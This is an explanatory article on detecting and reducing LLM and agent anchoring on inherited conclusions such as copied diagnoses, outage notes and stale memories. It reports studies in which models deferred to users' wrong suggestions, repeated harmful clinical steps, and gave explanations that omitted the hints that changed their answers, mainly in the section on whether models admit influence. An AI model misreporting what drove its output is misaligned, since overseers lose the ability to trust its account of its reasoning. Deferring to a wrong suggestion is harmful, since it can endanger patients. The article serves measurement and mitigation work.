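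Models can sometimes detect copying in a record. In *Privacy-Preserving Local Language Models for Longitudinal Data Retrieval in Chronic Dermatologic Disease* (2026), a model summarising a patient's record flagged similar entries from three visits as a possible copy-and-paste error. This is a single example, and it doesn't show whether the model gave those entries less weight.

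## How to detect an inherited conclusion at work

A model can flag a copied entry in a patient's record and still be influenced by it when answering. The surest way to check is to change the entry and see whether the answer changes. A team can run this test on its own pipeline (the chain of models and programs that handles its documents) without access to a model's internals.

### Running a paired test

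Suppose a company uses a model to read the logs and notes from each server outage and name the root cause. In one file, an engineer's note reads "Root cause: misconfigured database", but the company later proved that an expired security certificate was to blame. A paired test on this file has four steps:

1. Find the conclusions in the input. Here that means the engineer's note and every ticket or chat message that repeats it.
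2. Make versions that differ only in the conclusion. One leaves it out, one states a plausible rival, and one states the correct cause.
3. Run the model several times on each version, because its answers vary from run to run.
4. Compare the answers.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | What the note says | Answers in four runs |
|---|---|---|
| As found | "Root cause: misconfigured database" | Database 4 |
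| Removed | "Engineers met at 14:00 to discuss the outage" | Certificate 3, database 1 |
| Rival | "Root cause: full disk" | Full disk 3, certificate 1 |
| Correct | "Root cause: expired certificate" | Certificate 4 |

The logs contained enough evidence for the model to find the certificate by itself, but it usually named whatever cause was in the note.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for judging a single case. A suggestion counts as influential if the model gives the suggested answer after seeing it, but in at most one of four runs without it. If the model gives that answer in three or four of those runs, the suggestion counts as having made no difference. The rule excludes cases with exactly two. By this rule, the note influenced the model.

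In the "removed" version, a neutral sentence replaces the conclusion because a visible gap can be a distraction. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, replaced words with the marker "REDACTED" and acknowledges that such unusual text might itself change a model's behaviour. If the pipeline writes summaries instead of naming a cause, the propagation rate can replace accuracy as the measure. Average quality scores are not a suitable replacement because they did not reveal the diagnoses that Liu and colleagues planted.

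### When deleting conclusions does more harm than good

One file can't show whether such notes help overall. Suppose the company repeats the test on several hundred past outages with confirmed causes. The model is right 70% of the time without a note, 85% with a correct note and 50% with a wrong one. If w is the share of notes that are wrong, its accuracy with notes, in per cent, is

accuracy = 85 × (1 − w) + 50 × w = 85 − 35w

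The notes neither help nor harm when this equals 70. A correct note adds 15 points and a wrong one takes away 20, so the break-even share of wrong notes is w = 15/(15 + 20), or about 43%.

| Share of notes that are wrong | Accuracy with notes | Effect of deleting all notes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | −15.0 |
| 10% | 81.5% | −11.5 |
| 25% | 76.3% | −6.3 |
| 43% | 70.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 64.0% | +6.0 |
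| 100% | 50.0% | +20.0 |

A test that uses only wrong notes measures only the bottom row. It would suggest that deleting every note gains 20 points, but a company with 10% wrong notes would lose 11.5 points by doing so. Several of the experiments on models used only misleading text, so they cannot show whether a pipeline would do better without its inherited conclusions.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake caused by a wrong note did three times as much harm as any other, the 20 would count as 60, and the break-even share would fall to 15/75, or 20%.

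It also assumes that outages with wrong notes are no harder than the rest, but engineers probably write most of their wrong notes about confusing outages. If the model alone solved only 55% of the outages with wrong notes, a wrong note would lower its success rate by 5 points instead of 20, and the break-even share would rise to 75%. The company can avoid this assumption by running the model on a random sample of real files with and without their own notes. But if 10% of notes are wrong, a sample of 200 files contains only about 20 wrong notes, which is too few to measure their effect precisely, so the constructed versions are still useful.

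### Removing every copy

A tester who deletes the engineer's note but misses the ticket that repeats it may wrongly decide that the conclusion had no effect. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found the same serious problem with ordinary facts in long documents. They first hid only the place where a benchmark's creators had marked the answer, then hid every place that stated it. When a fact appeared more than once, 41% to 56% of the answers that four models had got right stayed right after the first step but not after the second. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 30 of 32 questions with the marked place hidden, but only 17 with every copy hidden.

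Software can find many of the copies. In tests with three of the models, hiding the copies that software detected produced 78% of the extra effect of hiding all the copies that Yuan and colleagues had annotated. Indirect traces are harder to remove. If a tester deletes "pneumonia" from a patient's record, an order for antibiotics may still suggest it, but the order is a real event that belongs in the model's input. A paired test that finds no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds an effect.

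Agents complicate the test further, because each action changes what the agent sees next. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) save an agent's state just before an action and continue from there twice, once with all its memories and once with a single memory neutralised. Both continuations start with the same tools, environment and random seed. They repeat each pair and take a majority vote on what changed. They designed the method for memories that lead agents into harmful actions, but the replay would work equally well for memories that contain honest mistakes.

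The main drawback is the amount of computation required. An agent with five memories needs five extra runs for each decision, and every run continues to the end of the task. Pan and colleagues therefore do the replays in advance and use the results to train a model that estimates the risk from each memory with less computation. The replays also need a safe copy of the environment so that the agent doesn't repeat real actions, such as sending an email.

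### Attributing an answer to passages

Researchers have developed ways to score every passage in a long input by its influence on an answer. The basic method, leave-one-out attribution, removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes:

influence of a passage = log(probability with all passages) − log(probability without that passage)

If removing the engineer's note cuts the probability of "database" from 80% to 20%, the note's influence is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If a copy of the note elsewhere keeps the probability at 78% after the removal, the note's influence is only about 0.03.

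An input with 500 passages needs 500 extra runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that far fewer can be enough. The number of runs their method needs depends on how much error the user will accept, not on the length of the text, if the model responds smoothly as parts of the text gradually fade out. They have tested the method only on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and it requires access to the model's internal calculations.

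Low scores are also hard to interpret because the model might have blamed the database without the note, since databases often cause outages. Removing the note would then change little. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then gave the models questions with three passages from those documents and three from documents the models had not been trained on. Scores from four attribution methods distinguished the two kinds of passage hardly better than a coin toss, with a best result of 52%.

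*Cited but Unused* (2026) also found that deleting one passage at a time, known as leave-one-out, is a poor way to identify where a claim came from. It scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out may still help a team choose which conclusions to put through a full paired test, especially if the team first groups the copies of each conclusion and treats each group as one passage.

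### Whether models admit the influence

Asking a model what it relied on would take much less compute than rerunning it. Zhou and colleagues gave 11 leading models general-knowledge questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end with a line naming any information their answer depended on. The researchers checked these lines using the removal rule.

Nine of the models mentioned the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini mentioned it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference, so a mention was weak evidence that the suggestion had changed the answer. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better, at 55% and 23%.

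A model's reasoning sometimes includes an acknowledgement that its answer omits. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same texts gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

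Models may also be less likely to mention hints that seem helpful, as an inherited diagnosis usually does. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In the medical tests in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, two of three commercial models almost never acknowledged a hint towards a wrong answer. The third acknowledged such hints more often but still followed them.

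On 150 medical exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones to what had influenced the model. A team that reviews only its model's mistakes could therefore overlook the influence of inherited conclusions that happened to be right.

Training can make these admissions more accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on the models' own answers, with the last line corrected to match the removal test. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on influential and uninfluential suggestions, rose from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Guessing scores 0.50. One trained model still made an error in about one response in six across several kinds of information. The training helped little, if at all, when the suggestion came as a note in the system prompt,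 the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. This is worrying for agents whose software loads stored notes there. Zhou and colleagues recommend using such statements to supplement removal tests in high-stakes work.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

A paired test can show that a conclusion changed an answer, but not how much evidence was behind the conclusion. Claim tracing measures that evidence by following each claim in the output back through its citations to the earliest source, then counting the independent sources. If a ticket cites a summary and the summary cites a chat message, the three count as one source. An engineer who separately examined the server would count as a second.

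Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested in *LaunderBench* whether models take into account that several sources share one origin. They wrote sets of web pages about invented subjects, such as the founding date of a place called Veramoor. Several pages repeated the date, but all relied on one anonymous guess. Across 100 such sets, seven of twelve models presented the claim as established fact in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five did so in at most 5%.

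The wording of the original page often revealed that it was a guess, so a model could be cautious without following any citations. Jiao and colleagues therefore ran another test in which all the pages used neutral wording and only the citation links differed. They also asked the models, as a separate task, to identify the origins. The table shows seven of the models' results out of 100 sets.

| Model | Called the claim established, one origin | Called it established, two independent origins | Identified the single origin when asked |
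|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 | 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 | 84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 99 | 0 |

One good source can establish a fact, so a high number in the first column is not necessarily a mistake. But a model that counted independent sources should have been clearly more confident with two than with one, and only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus were. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually find the single origin when asked, but this made little or no difference to their answers.

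Tracing therefore works better as a separate step with a recorded result. In another test, GPT-4o correctly marked 97 of 100 weakly sourced claims. When it answered from its own summary of the pages, it called 76 of the 100 claims established, but only 3 when the summary included the model's earlier mark.

All the pages in these tests had visible citations, which copied hospital notes often lack. A program can look for matching text and compare dates, but it can miss paraphrases, as in the Penn Medicine audit. Claims should be easier to trace in agent pipelines. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) points out that when agents compile a knowledge base, developers know where each claim is passed on and can log every step. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that stores a claim's source, evidence and history separately from its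 wording, though it doesn't check whether the claim is true.

A complete trail can still mislead. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a citation doesn't prove a claim is supported, since the cited source may be irrelevant to the claim or even contradict it. Independent sources can also contain the same mistake. For example, two doctors might examine a patient separately and both misread the same ambiguous symptom.

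### Logging what an agent does with contrary evidence

For agents that search, a team can log the same stages that Xiao and Yu recorded: finding contrary evidence, opening it and accepting it.

In a test of search order, Claude Opus 5 saw the wrong name listed first. It never chose that name in the 58 runs where it then opened a document supporting the right one, but it did in 43% of the 142 runs where it opened no such document. MiniMax M2.5 chose the wrong name in 66% of the runs where it opened a supporting document. Failure to open one would therefore be a useful warning sign for Opus, but checking for it would miss most of MiniMax's errors.

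An increase in how often an agent opens contrary documents can be just as misleading. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, MiniMax opened contrary documents 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate, though it opened them about as often as before.

Logs can also miss evidence that an agent has seen. The search results in these tests included nine-word previews that often revealed the name, so a document could influence an agent that never opened it. In a company's archive, unlike in these synthetic worlds, somebody has to decide which documents count as contrary evidence. To show that an agent used a particular document, a team still has to remove that document and run the agent again.

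### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for anchoring in a model's internal activity. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four small models 100 factual questions with numerical answers. Each question had nine options and followed a sentence containing a number from a slot machine. For one question, the right answer was 27 days, and the slot machine number was 15 in one version and 49 in another. The control version replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. Since the number has no bearing on the question, any shift towards it is anchoring.

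A model gives each option a score, called a logit, before choosing. The researchers measured how far the right answer was ahead of the slot-machine number:

m = score of the right answer − score of the slot-machine number

Suppose the scores are 6 and 2 in the control version, so m is 4. After the model reads the number, they are 5.5 and 3, so m is 2.5. The right answer still has the higher score, but its lead has shrunk by 1.5. The average lead shrank in all four models, by between 0.12 and 7.10.

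The researchers next looked for the parts of the model that carried the effect. A language model consists of many components joined by pathways, and the researchers ranked both by their apparent contribution to the change in m. To check a set of top-ranked pathways, they ran the control version but replaced the activity everywhere outside the set with activity from the version with the number. If m were 3.7 in the example, the set would have recovered (3.7 − 2.5)/(4 − 2.5), or 80%, of the lost lead.

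Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best method for ranking pathways recovered about 92% to 97% of the lead. The corresponding method for ranking whole components recovered only 60% to 71%. The effect seems to depend more on connections between components than on a few "biased" components, although pathways are also smaller units, which makes them easier to select precisely.

Pathways that the researchers found using low numbers worked almost as well for high numbers, but they did not always work after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. With low numbers, the top 5% of pathways found in the basic Qwen model recovered 92% of its lead, while the top 5% found in the tuned version recovered only 29% of it when used in the basic model. A detector built for one version of a model might therefore fail on the next.

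It is unknown whether a written diagnosis would affect a model through the same pathways. The method relies on a number that is also one of the answer options and has no value as evidence. "Known heart failure" in a triage note is evidence, so a shift towards that diagnosis would combine reasonable deference with anchoring, and the internal measurement could not separate the two. The models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, whereas a working agent writes long reports.

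*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a method that does not depend on numbers. It tracks how an agent's internal activity changes in response to a counterfactual question, to judge whether the agent has adapted or still holds a false memory. The agent doesn't have to write an answer, so the method avoids the problem of answers that don't mention what influenced them. But both methods need access to a model's internal activity, so a team using a commercial model over the internet would generally have to rely on paired tests, tracing and logs.

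## Ways to reduce the effect in agent pipelines

Deleting every inherited conclusion can do more harm than good, so most remedies keep the conclusions and try to stop the model from giving them too much weight. The easiest is to add a sentence to the prompt.

### Instructions in the prompt

Lopez and colleagues tested two such additions in their experiment with the misleading clinician. One was an admission of doubt at the start of the clinician's message ("I am not confident in my reasoning"), and the other was a system prompt that described the user as an inexperienced clinician. They tried each alone and both together on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without either addition, all three models had included the right diagnosis less often when given the misleading list.

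Every version of the warning reversed the loss for GPT-5 and Gemini. Claude listed the right diagnosis in 73.0% of runs with the admission of doubt, compared with 70.5% when it worked alone. All three models kept the large benefit they had gained from the expert's reasoning. The warning is practical because whoever adds it doesn't need to know whether the clinician is right.

The warnings helped less with ranking the right diagnosis first, where GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all. They also reduced moderately harmful advice more than potentially fatal advice. Averaged over the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, while the share for potentially fatal steps fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without a warning and between 37.0% and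 51.9% with one. The test had only about 27 such steps, so that range is a difference of just four steps.

Lopez and colleagues suggest software that asks clinicians to flag their uncertainty and passes those flags to the model. Adding the same caveat to every note instead would not help the model decide which notes to doubt, and it would misrepresent doctors who were sure. The flags could help with tentative diagnoses, but not when a doctor is confident and wrong.

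Another kind of instruction tells the model to ignore irrelevant details. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, gave six models a case of repeated shaking episodes with loss of consciousness, for which guidelines supported a diagnosis of epilepsy. In one version the patient was a male banker from Texas, and in the other an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. The instruction was to give the most likely diagnosis "after all irrelevant facts are removed". Each model answered each version ten times.

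| Model | Banker, no instruction | Woman, no instruction | Banker, with instruction | Woman, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Overall accuracy rose from 36% to 55%, and the average gap between the two patients narrowed from 45 to 27 points. Most of the narrowing came from Gemini, without which the gap would have gone from 40 to 32. Grok's gap nearly disappeared, mainly because Grok stopped recognising epilepsy in the banker. In a second case, about treatment, the gap shrank from 25 points to 8. Two invented cases are weak evidence of how the instruction would work on others. The instruction is also less suited to an inherited diagnosis, which is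 relevant to the case even when it is wrong.

Asking a model to think more widely may work better than asking it to watch for bias. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang had GPT-4o-mini play patients convinced of a wrong diagnosis. The patients still reported facts that contradicted their belief but stressed those that fitted it. Six older models from OpenAI and Google held three-round consultations with the patients, then chose from four answers. Over 1,273 exam cases, the models were 7 to 39 points less accurate with these patients than with neutral ones.

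Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy in all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points, and telling them to separate objective from subjective information changed it by −7.0 to +2.5. This resembles the findings on clinicians, where listing alternatives seems more promising than being aware of bias. Reducing the randomness of the models' answers did not help, and made some of the weaker models more likely to agree with the patient.

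Instructions can also change what search agents read. Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on agents whose user had suggested a wrong answer. The first told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis". Qwen3-Next then opened contrary documents 22.5 points more often and became 23.0 points more accurate. The second told the agent to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. This barely changed Qwen's accuracy, although Qwen's main problem had been failing to open contrary documents. An agent whose searches have shown it only the user's suggested answer can follow the second instruction without learning anything new.

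MiniMax M2.5's logs show that the first instruction made it less accurate. Both instructions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the wrong suggestion had not misled. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and a team would need to try either instruction on its own model before relying on it.

### Rewriting the text before the model reasons

A pipeline can reword the text instead of asking the model to discount the wording. *Same Illness, Different Voice* tested changes in wording on 1,000 exam cases, each retold in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money troubles and the other by family and tradition. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of eleven models chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for hallucinations. Eight of the eleven correctly chose frontotemporal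 dementia when they read the clinical version, which said "no hallucinations".

In the two main remedies, the model first converted the patient's account into either a fixed list of fields, such as symptoms, medications and test results, or ordinary clinical prose. It then answered from that version alone. The table shows averages for the eleven models.

| What the model did | Accuracy, clinician's voice | Accuracy, patients' voices | Gap (points) |
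|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Answered after an instruction to ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Same instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Extracted facts into fields, then answered | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrote the account as clinical prose, then answered | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Extraction and rewriting both halved the gap, but extraction did so by making the answers worse for every version, most of all the clinician's. A team that measured only the gap would have thought the two methods equally good. The extracted fields preserved 72% to 80% of the facts, while the rewritten prose preserved 81% to 96%. The fields had no place for home remedies or exposures, so a better list of fields might lose less.

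Rewriting can also introduce serious errors. When models rewrote patients' accounts as prose, 34% of the versions gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically eight years off. Between 19% and 29% contained an invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose, and stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were common. If the pipeline saved that phrase to the record, the next reader would start from a conclusion that nobody had reached. *Same Illness, Different Voice* recommends keeping the patient's own words in view and limiting the rewrite to values in the source. All of the models were open and had at most 24 billion parameters, so a larger model might invent less.

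Rewriting helped less in a study by Huang and colleagues, who asked models to turn stigmatising notes into neutral ones before choosing a treatment. For each of the four conditions, they used the model that the stigmatising language had affected most. Answering from the rewritten note worked less well than giving the model more time to reason about the original. But the extra reasoning helped less as the number of stigmatising sentences grew, and it made almost no difference for Gemini on the most heavily stigmatising cirrhosis notes.

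Huang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble identifying the language that influences them. The instructions may also have been hard to follow, because the models had to keep all objective information and a phrase like "poor effort with range of motion testing" mixes a finding with a judgement. In the patients' accounts, by contrast, most of what the rewrite had to drop was not medical. A wrong diagnosis would be even harder to remove this way, because a faithful rewrite of "known heart failure" keeps the diagnosis.

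### Removing repeated text

Models often treat repetition as confirmation, so a pipeline could reduce thirty copies of a diagnosis to one. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of such a filter on real records. Its program, TRACE, uses Epic's database to find which templates and earlier notes went into each note, then looks for the matching passages. It deletes template text and keeps only the first instance of copied text. A second step looks for repeated sentences and paragraphs that the first step missed.

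In the full records of 1,000 patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. Cahoon and colleagues then compared models on original and shortened notes from several other groups of patients. The tasks included extracting facts, such as a liver patient's other illnesses, and predicting outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days. The main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. F1 changed by between −0.011 and +0.018 across the prediction tasks, and average F1 changed by less than 0.01 in both extraction groups. Shorter inputs would also save one large hospital system a projected $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three years, depending on the model's price.

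None of the tasks tested whether the filter protects a model from a wrong label. In Hirschtick's patient's record, it would leave the first "PE" and remove many of the later ones, which is reasonable because the copies added little evidence. But it ignores passages shorter than 50 characters, so it would remove a short label only as part of a longer copied block, and it can't recognise a paraphrase. It can also discard evidence. If a doctor re-examines a patient and deliberately keeps yesterday's wording because nothing has changed, the filter deletes the only sign of the second examination. A safer version, which none of these studies tried, would keep one copy of the text, list who repeated it and when, and note which of them had checked it.

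### Separate sessions and repeated runs

A reader who never saw the earlier conclusion can't anchor on it, so developers sometimes ask a new session to review a model's work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this with other kinds of review on 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 did all the reviews.

| Who reviewed the work | What the reviewer could see | Share of errors found | F1 |
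|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Only the finished work | 27.1% | 0.286 |
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 0.271 |
| New session with the request | The original request and the finished work | 21.8% | 0.238 |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 0.217 |

The new session clearly did better than a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over both. Song later excluded one set of single reviews because its records could not be verified, and the advantage over single reviews was no longer significant. The new sessions also reviewed the Korean work in English, which complicates the comparison. A second review therefore seems to work better in a new session, but this experiment doesn't show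 that it works better than a single review in the original one.

The new session had only the finished work, which limited the errors it could catch. If a report attributes an outage to a misconfigured database and includes no logs, a reviewer can check the reasoning but can't confirm the cause. To get the kind of second opinion Elmore and colleagues recommend, a pipeline would have to give the new session the evidence and hide the conclusion. Lopez and colleagues also recommend getting a model's own list of diagnoses before the clinician shares theirs. The model may still change its answer afterwards, as GPT-4o nearly always did when a clinician argued with it, but its first answer would remain on record.

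Zuo and colleagues tried dividing the work differently. One model talked to the patient, and a reasoning model, o1-mini, read the transcript and made the diagnosis.

| Model that talked to the patient | Biased patient, same model diagnosed | Biased patient, o1-mini diagnosed | Neutral patient, o1-mini diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | 63.7% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | 65.8% | 78.3% |
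| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 75.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 72.8% | 85.2% |

Zuo and colleagues credit the separation for the gains in the first five rows, but o1-mini was also a stronger diagnostician. Splitting the task made o1-mini easier to mislead. When it handled the whole consultation itself, biased patients lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 87.2% with neutral patients to 85.1%. When it worked from another model's transcript, biased patients lowered its accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points.

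One likely reason is that the transcript included the first model's replies. If that model had started to agree with the patient, the transcript gave o1-mini two opinions instead of one. o1-mini also couldn't ask the patient questions. Passing on only the patient's answers, or letting the second model ask follow-up questions, might preserve more of the benefit, but Zuo and colleagues did not test either.

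Another way to use several runs is to keep only the recommendations that recur. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, keeping only next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs left far fewer of the clinician's harmful suggestions. This filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps and discarded 20.5%. It takes 20 times as much computation as a single answer.

A majority filter removes occasional errors but reinforces frequent ones. Suppose one harmful step appears in 30% of a model's runs and another in 70%. A doctor who asks once has those same chances of seeing each step, but with the filter they become about 2% and 95%. If an inherited conclusion consistently misleads a model, repeating the run will make the wrong answer look more certain. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, repeated a third of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs, so all of those would have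 passed the filter.

### Deciding what to check

None of the methods so far identifies which memories an agent should verify. In Nakayashiki's experiments, agents usually failed to check an outdated ban on discounts, but nearly always accepted the correction once they saw it. A natural remedy is to show agents which sources have changed. Nakayashiki added to each memory the date of its latest source record. Three of these records, including the one about discounts, were newer than the memories based on them.

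The dates did not clearly help. Agents checked the discount record 4 points less often with them, with an uncertainty range of 11.3 points less to 3.3 points more. An agent can see from a date that something has changed, but not whether the change matters for its decision. Some agents checked one of the other updated records instead.

A one-sentence rule about content worked much better. It told agents to prefer checking memories that "state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions". Nakayashiki tested it in a store where three memories stated limits and only the discount ban was out of date. With two checks, the agents made the correct decision in all 150 runs, compared with 16 of 150 without the rule. Assigning one of the checks directly to the discount record had produced 149 correct decisions. The rule did no detectable harm when the ban was still valid. An equally short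 rule to check the oldest memories had no effect on the agents' decisions, so advice about checking was not enough by itself to produce the gain.

However, the rule selects limits by relevance and does not detect outdated ones. In this store, the most relevant limit was also the outdated one, because it banned the action that had become attractive. With two checks and three limits, a random choice would have included the outdated one two thirds of the time. With only one check, the rule led agents to the discount record in 43.7% of runs, not far above the one third expected by chance, and the rate for individual models ranged from 12% to 96%.

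A larger memory would make this harder. If twelve limits apply to the options an agent is considering and one is out of date, two random checks will find it one time in six. The rule would never lead the agent to check an outdated memory that states no limit, such as "new customers finish the set-up in two days". The agent could make a bad plan based on that memory while using its checks to confirm prohibitions that are still valid. Nakayashiki did not test a larger memory or one with outdated entries that state no limit.

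### Memory that can withdraw a conclusion

In the discount experiment, the archive already linked the old record to the newer one that overruled it. A memory system that acted on this link could have marked the ban as withdrawn before any agent read it, without a check. To do this, the system has to store the links between records as well as their text.

First, the pipeline must keep observations separate from conclusions. An accurate log entry such as "the service returned an error at 10:02 on Tuesday" stays true, but the conclusion "the service is broken" may be false by 10:03. The pipeline must also link each conclusion to the observations behind it, so that an agent reading "API X failed" can see whether the entry is based on one failed call or twenty.

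Computer scientists worked out what to do with such links long before language models. Doyle (1979), in *A Truth Maintenance System*, described a program that records the reasons for each of its beliefs and updates the beliefs when the reasons change. Its central rule has two parts:

- A belief stands as long as at least one of its reasons holds.
- A reason holds if everything it relies on stands and none of its listed exceptions does.

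The agent blamed the database for its failing tests on Tuesday, and an engineer repaired the database on Wednesday. Applying the rule to this agent after the repair gives the following results.

| Entry | Rests on | Status after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A. Tests could not connect to the database on Tuesday | Test log | Stands, because it did happen |
| B. The settings file contains an old database address | Settings file | Replaced by the new address |
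| C. The tests fail because the database is misconfigured | A and B together | Withdrawn |
| D. Skip the database tests for now | C | Withdrawn |
| E. Summary for the next session: "database misconfigured" | C | Withdrawn |

Entry E is a summary that relies on C and adds no evidence, so it loses its support when C does, however many times other sessions repeat it. Two notes that cite only each other would not count as supported, because neither leads back to an observation. If someone had separately tested the database and found another fault, C would have a second reason and would remain after the repair. Exceptions are useful for rules such as the discount ban, which could apply "unless a newer record lifts it".

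When the system withdraws a conclusion, it no longer has a reason to believe it, but the conclusion may still be true. The method also depends on complete records. If the engineer repairs the database and nobody rereads the settings file, B stays in place, along with everything that depends on it. A language model would probably have to write many of the links itself, and models' explanations often omit what influenced their output. The system could then withdraw a sound conclusion because the model left out a reason for it, or keep a bad one because the model invented a reason.

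Expiry dates offer some protection against changes that nobody records. After a set time, the system marks an entry as due for checking rather than deleting it, because deleting something like a true penicillin allergy would be dangerous. The right interval depends on the subject, since a server's status may change within minutes and a blood group almost never does. Short intervals bring back the original problem of having too many memories to check.

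Nakayashiki cites several recent proposals for memory systems that revoke or time-limit outdated entries. But none of the experiments described here compared an agent that used such a system with one that used ordinary notes, so the effect on anchoring is untested. Truth maintenance works well for conclusions that have lost their support, but it doesn't correct a conclusion that was wrong from the start if the observations behind it are still valid.

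### One wrong conclusion in a combined pipeline

Consider again the outage caused by an expired security certificate. At 14:05 an engineer writes "Root cause: misconfigured database", based on a log line that says the service could not connect to the database. A ticket and a chat message repeat the claim, and somebody adds a rule to the agent's memory: "Do not restart the service until the database is reconfigured." The next day, an agent has to write the incident report and decide whether to restart the service. A pipeline that combined these remedies could work as follows:

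1. A program stores the log lines as observations and the engineer's claim as a conclusion. It links the ticket and the chat message to the claim as copies, and links the rule to the claim as something that depends on it.
2. A first session reads the logs without the claim. It names the certificate in three of four runs and the database in one, and the pipeline saves these answers.
3. A second session reads the logs along with the claim, which the pipeline has labelled "unconfirmed". It names the database. The disagreement alerts the pipeline that the note may be influencing the answer.
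4. The agent has two checks. It uses the first on the rule, because the rule limits an action it is considering, and finds that everything leads back to one log line that either cause could explain. It uses the second on the certificate's record, which shows that the certificate expired at 13:58, just before the outage.
5. The agent records the certificate as the cause. An engineer confirms it, and the system withdraws the claim about the database, both copies and the rule.
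6. A new session reviews the report against the logs, without seeing the conversation that produced it.

The engineer's note stays available throughout, so the second session could still have used it if it had been right. In that case, the several extra runs and two checks would only have confirmed the note. A team might therefore reserve the full procedure for decisions that are hard to reverse.

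The evidence for the steps is uneven. The warning in step 3 and the rule for choosing checks in step 4 each did well in one experiment, while starting a new session, as in step 6, had mixed results. Hiding the claim in step 2 resembles the runs in which Lopez's models worked alone, but nobody tested what a pipeline should do when the two sessions disagree. Neither the memory design in steps 1 and 5 nor the combination of all the steps has had a test of this kind.

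The wrong conclusion could also get through every step undetected. If the monitoring software never recorded the certificate's expiry, the first session would probably also attribute the failure to the database. The pipeline could then treat the two sessions' agreement as independent confirmation, even though both answers came from the same ambiguous log line.
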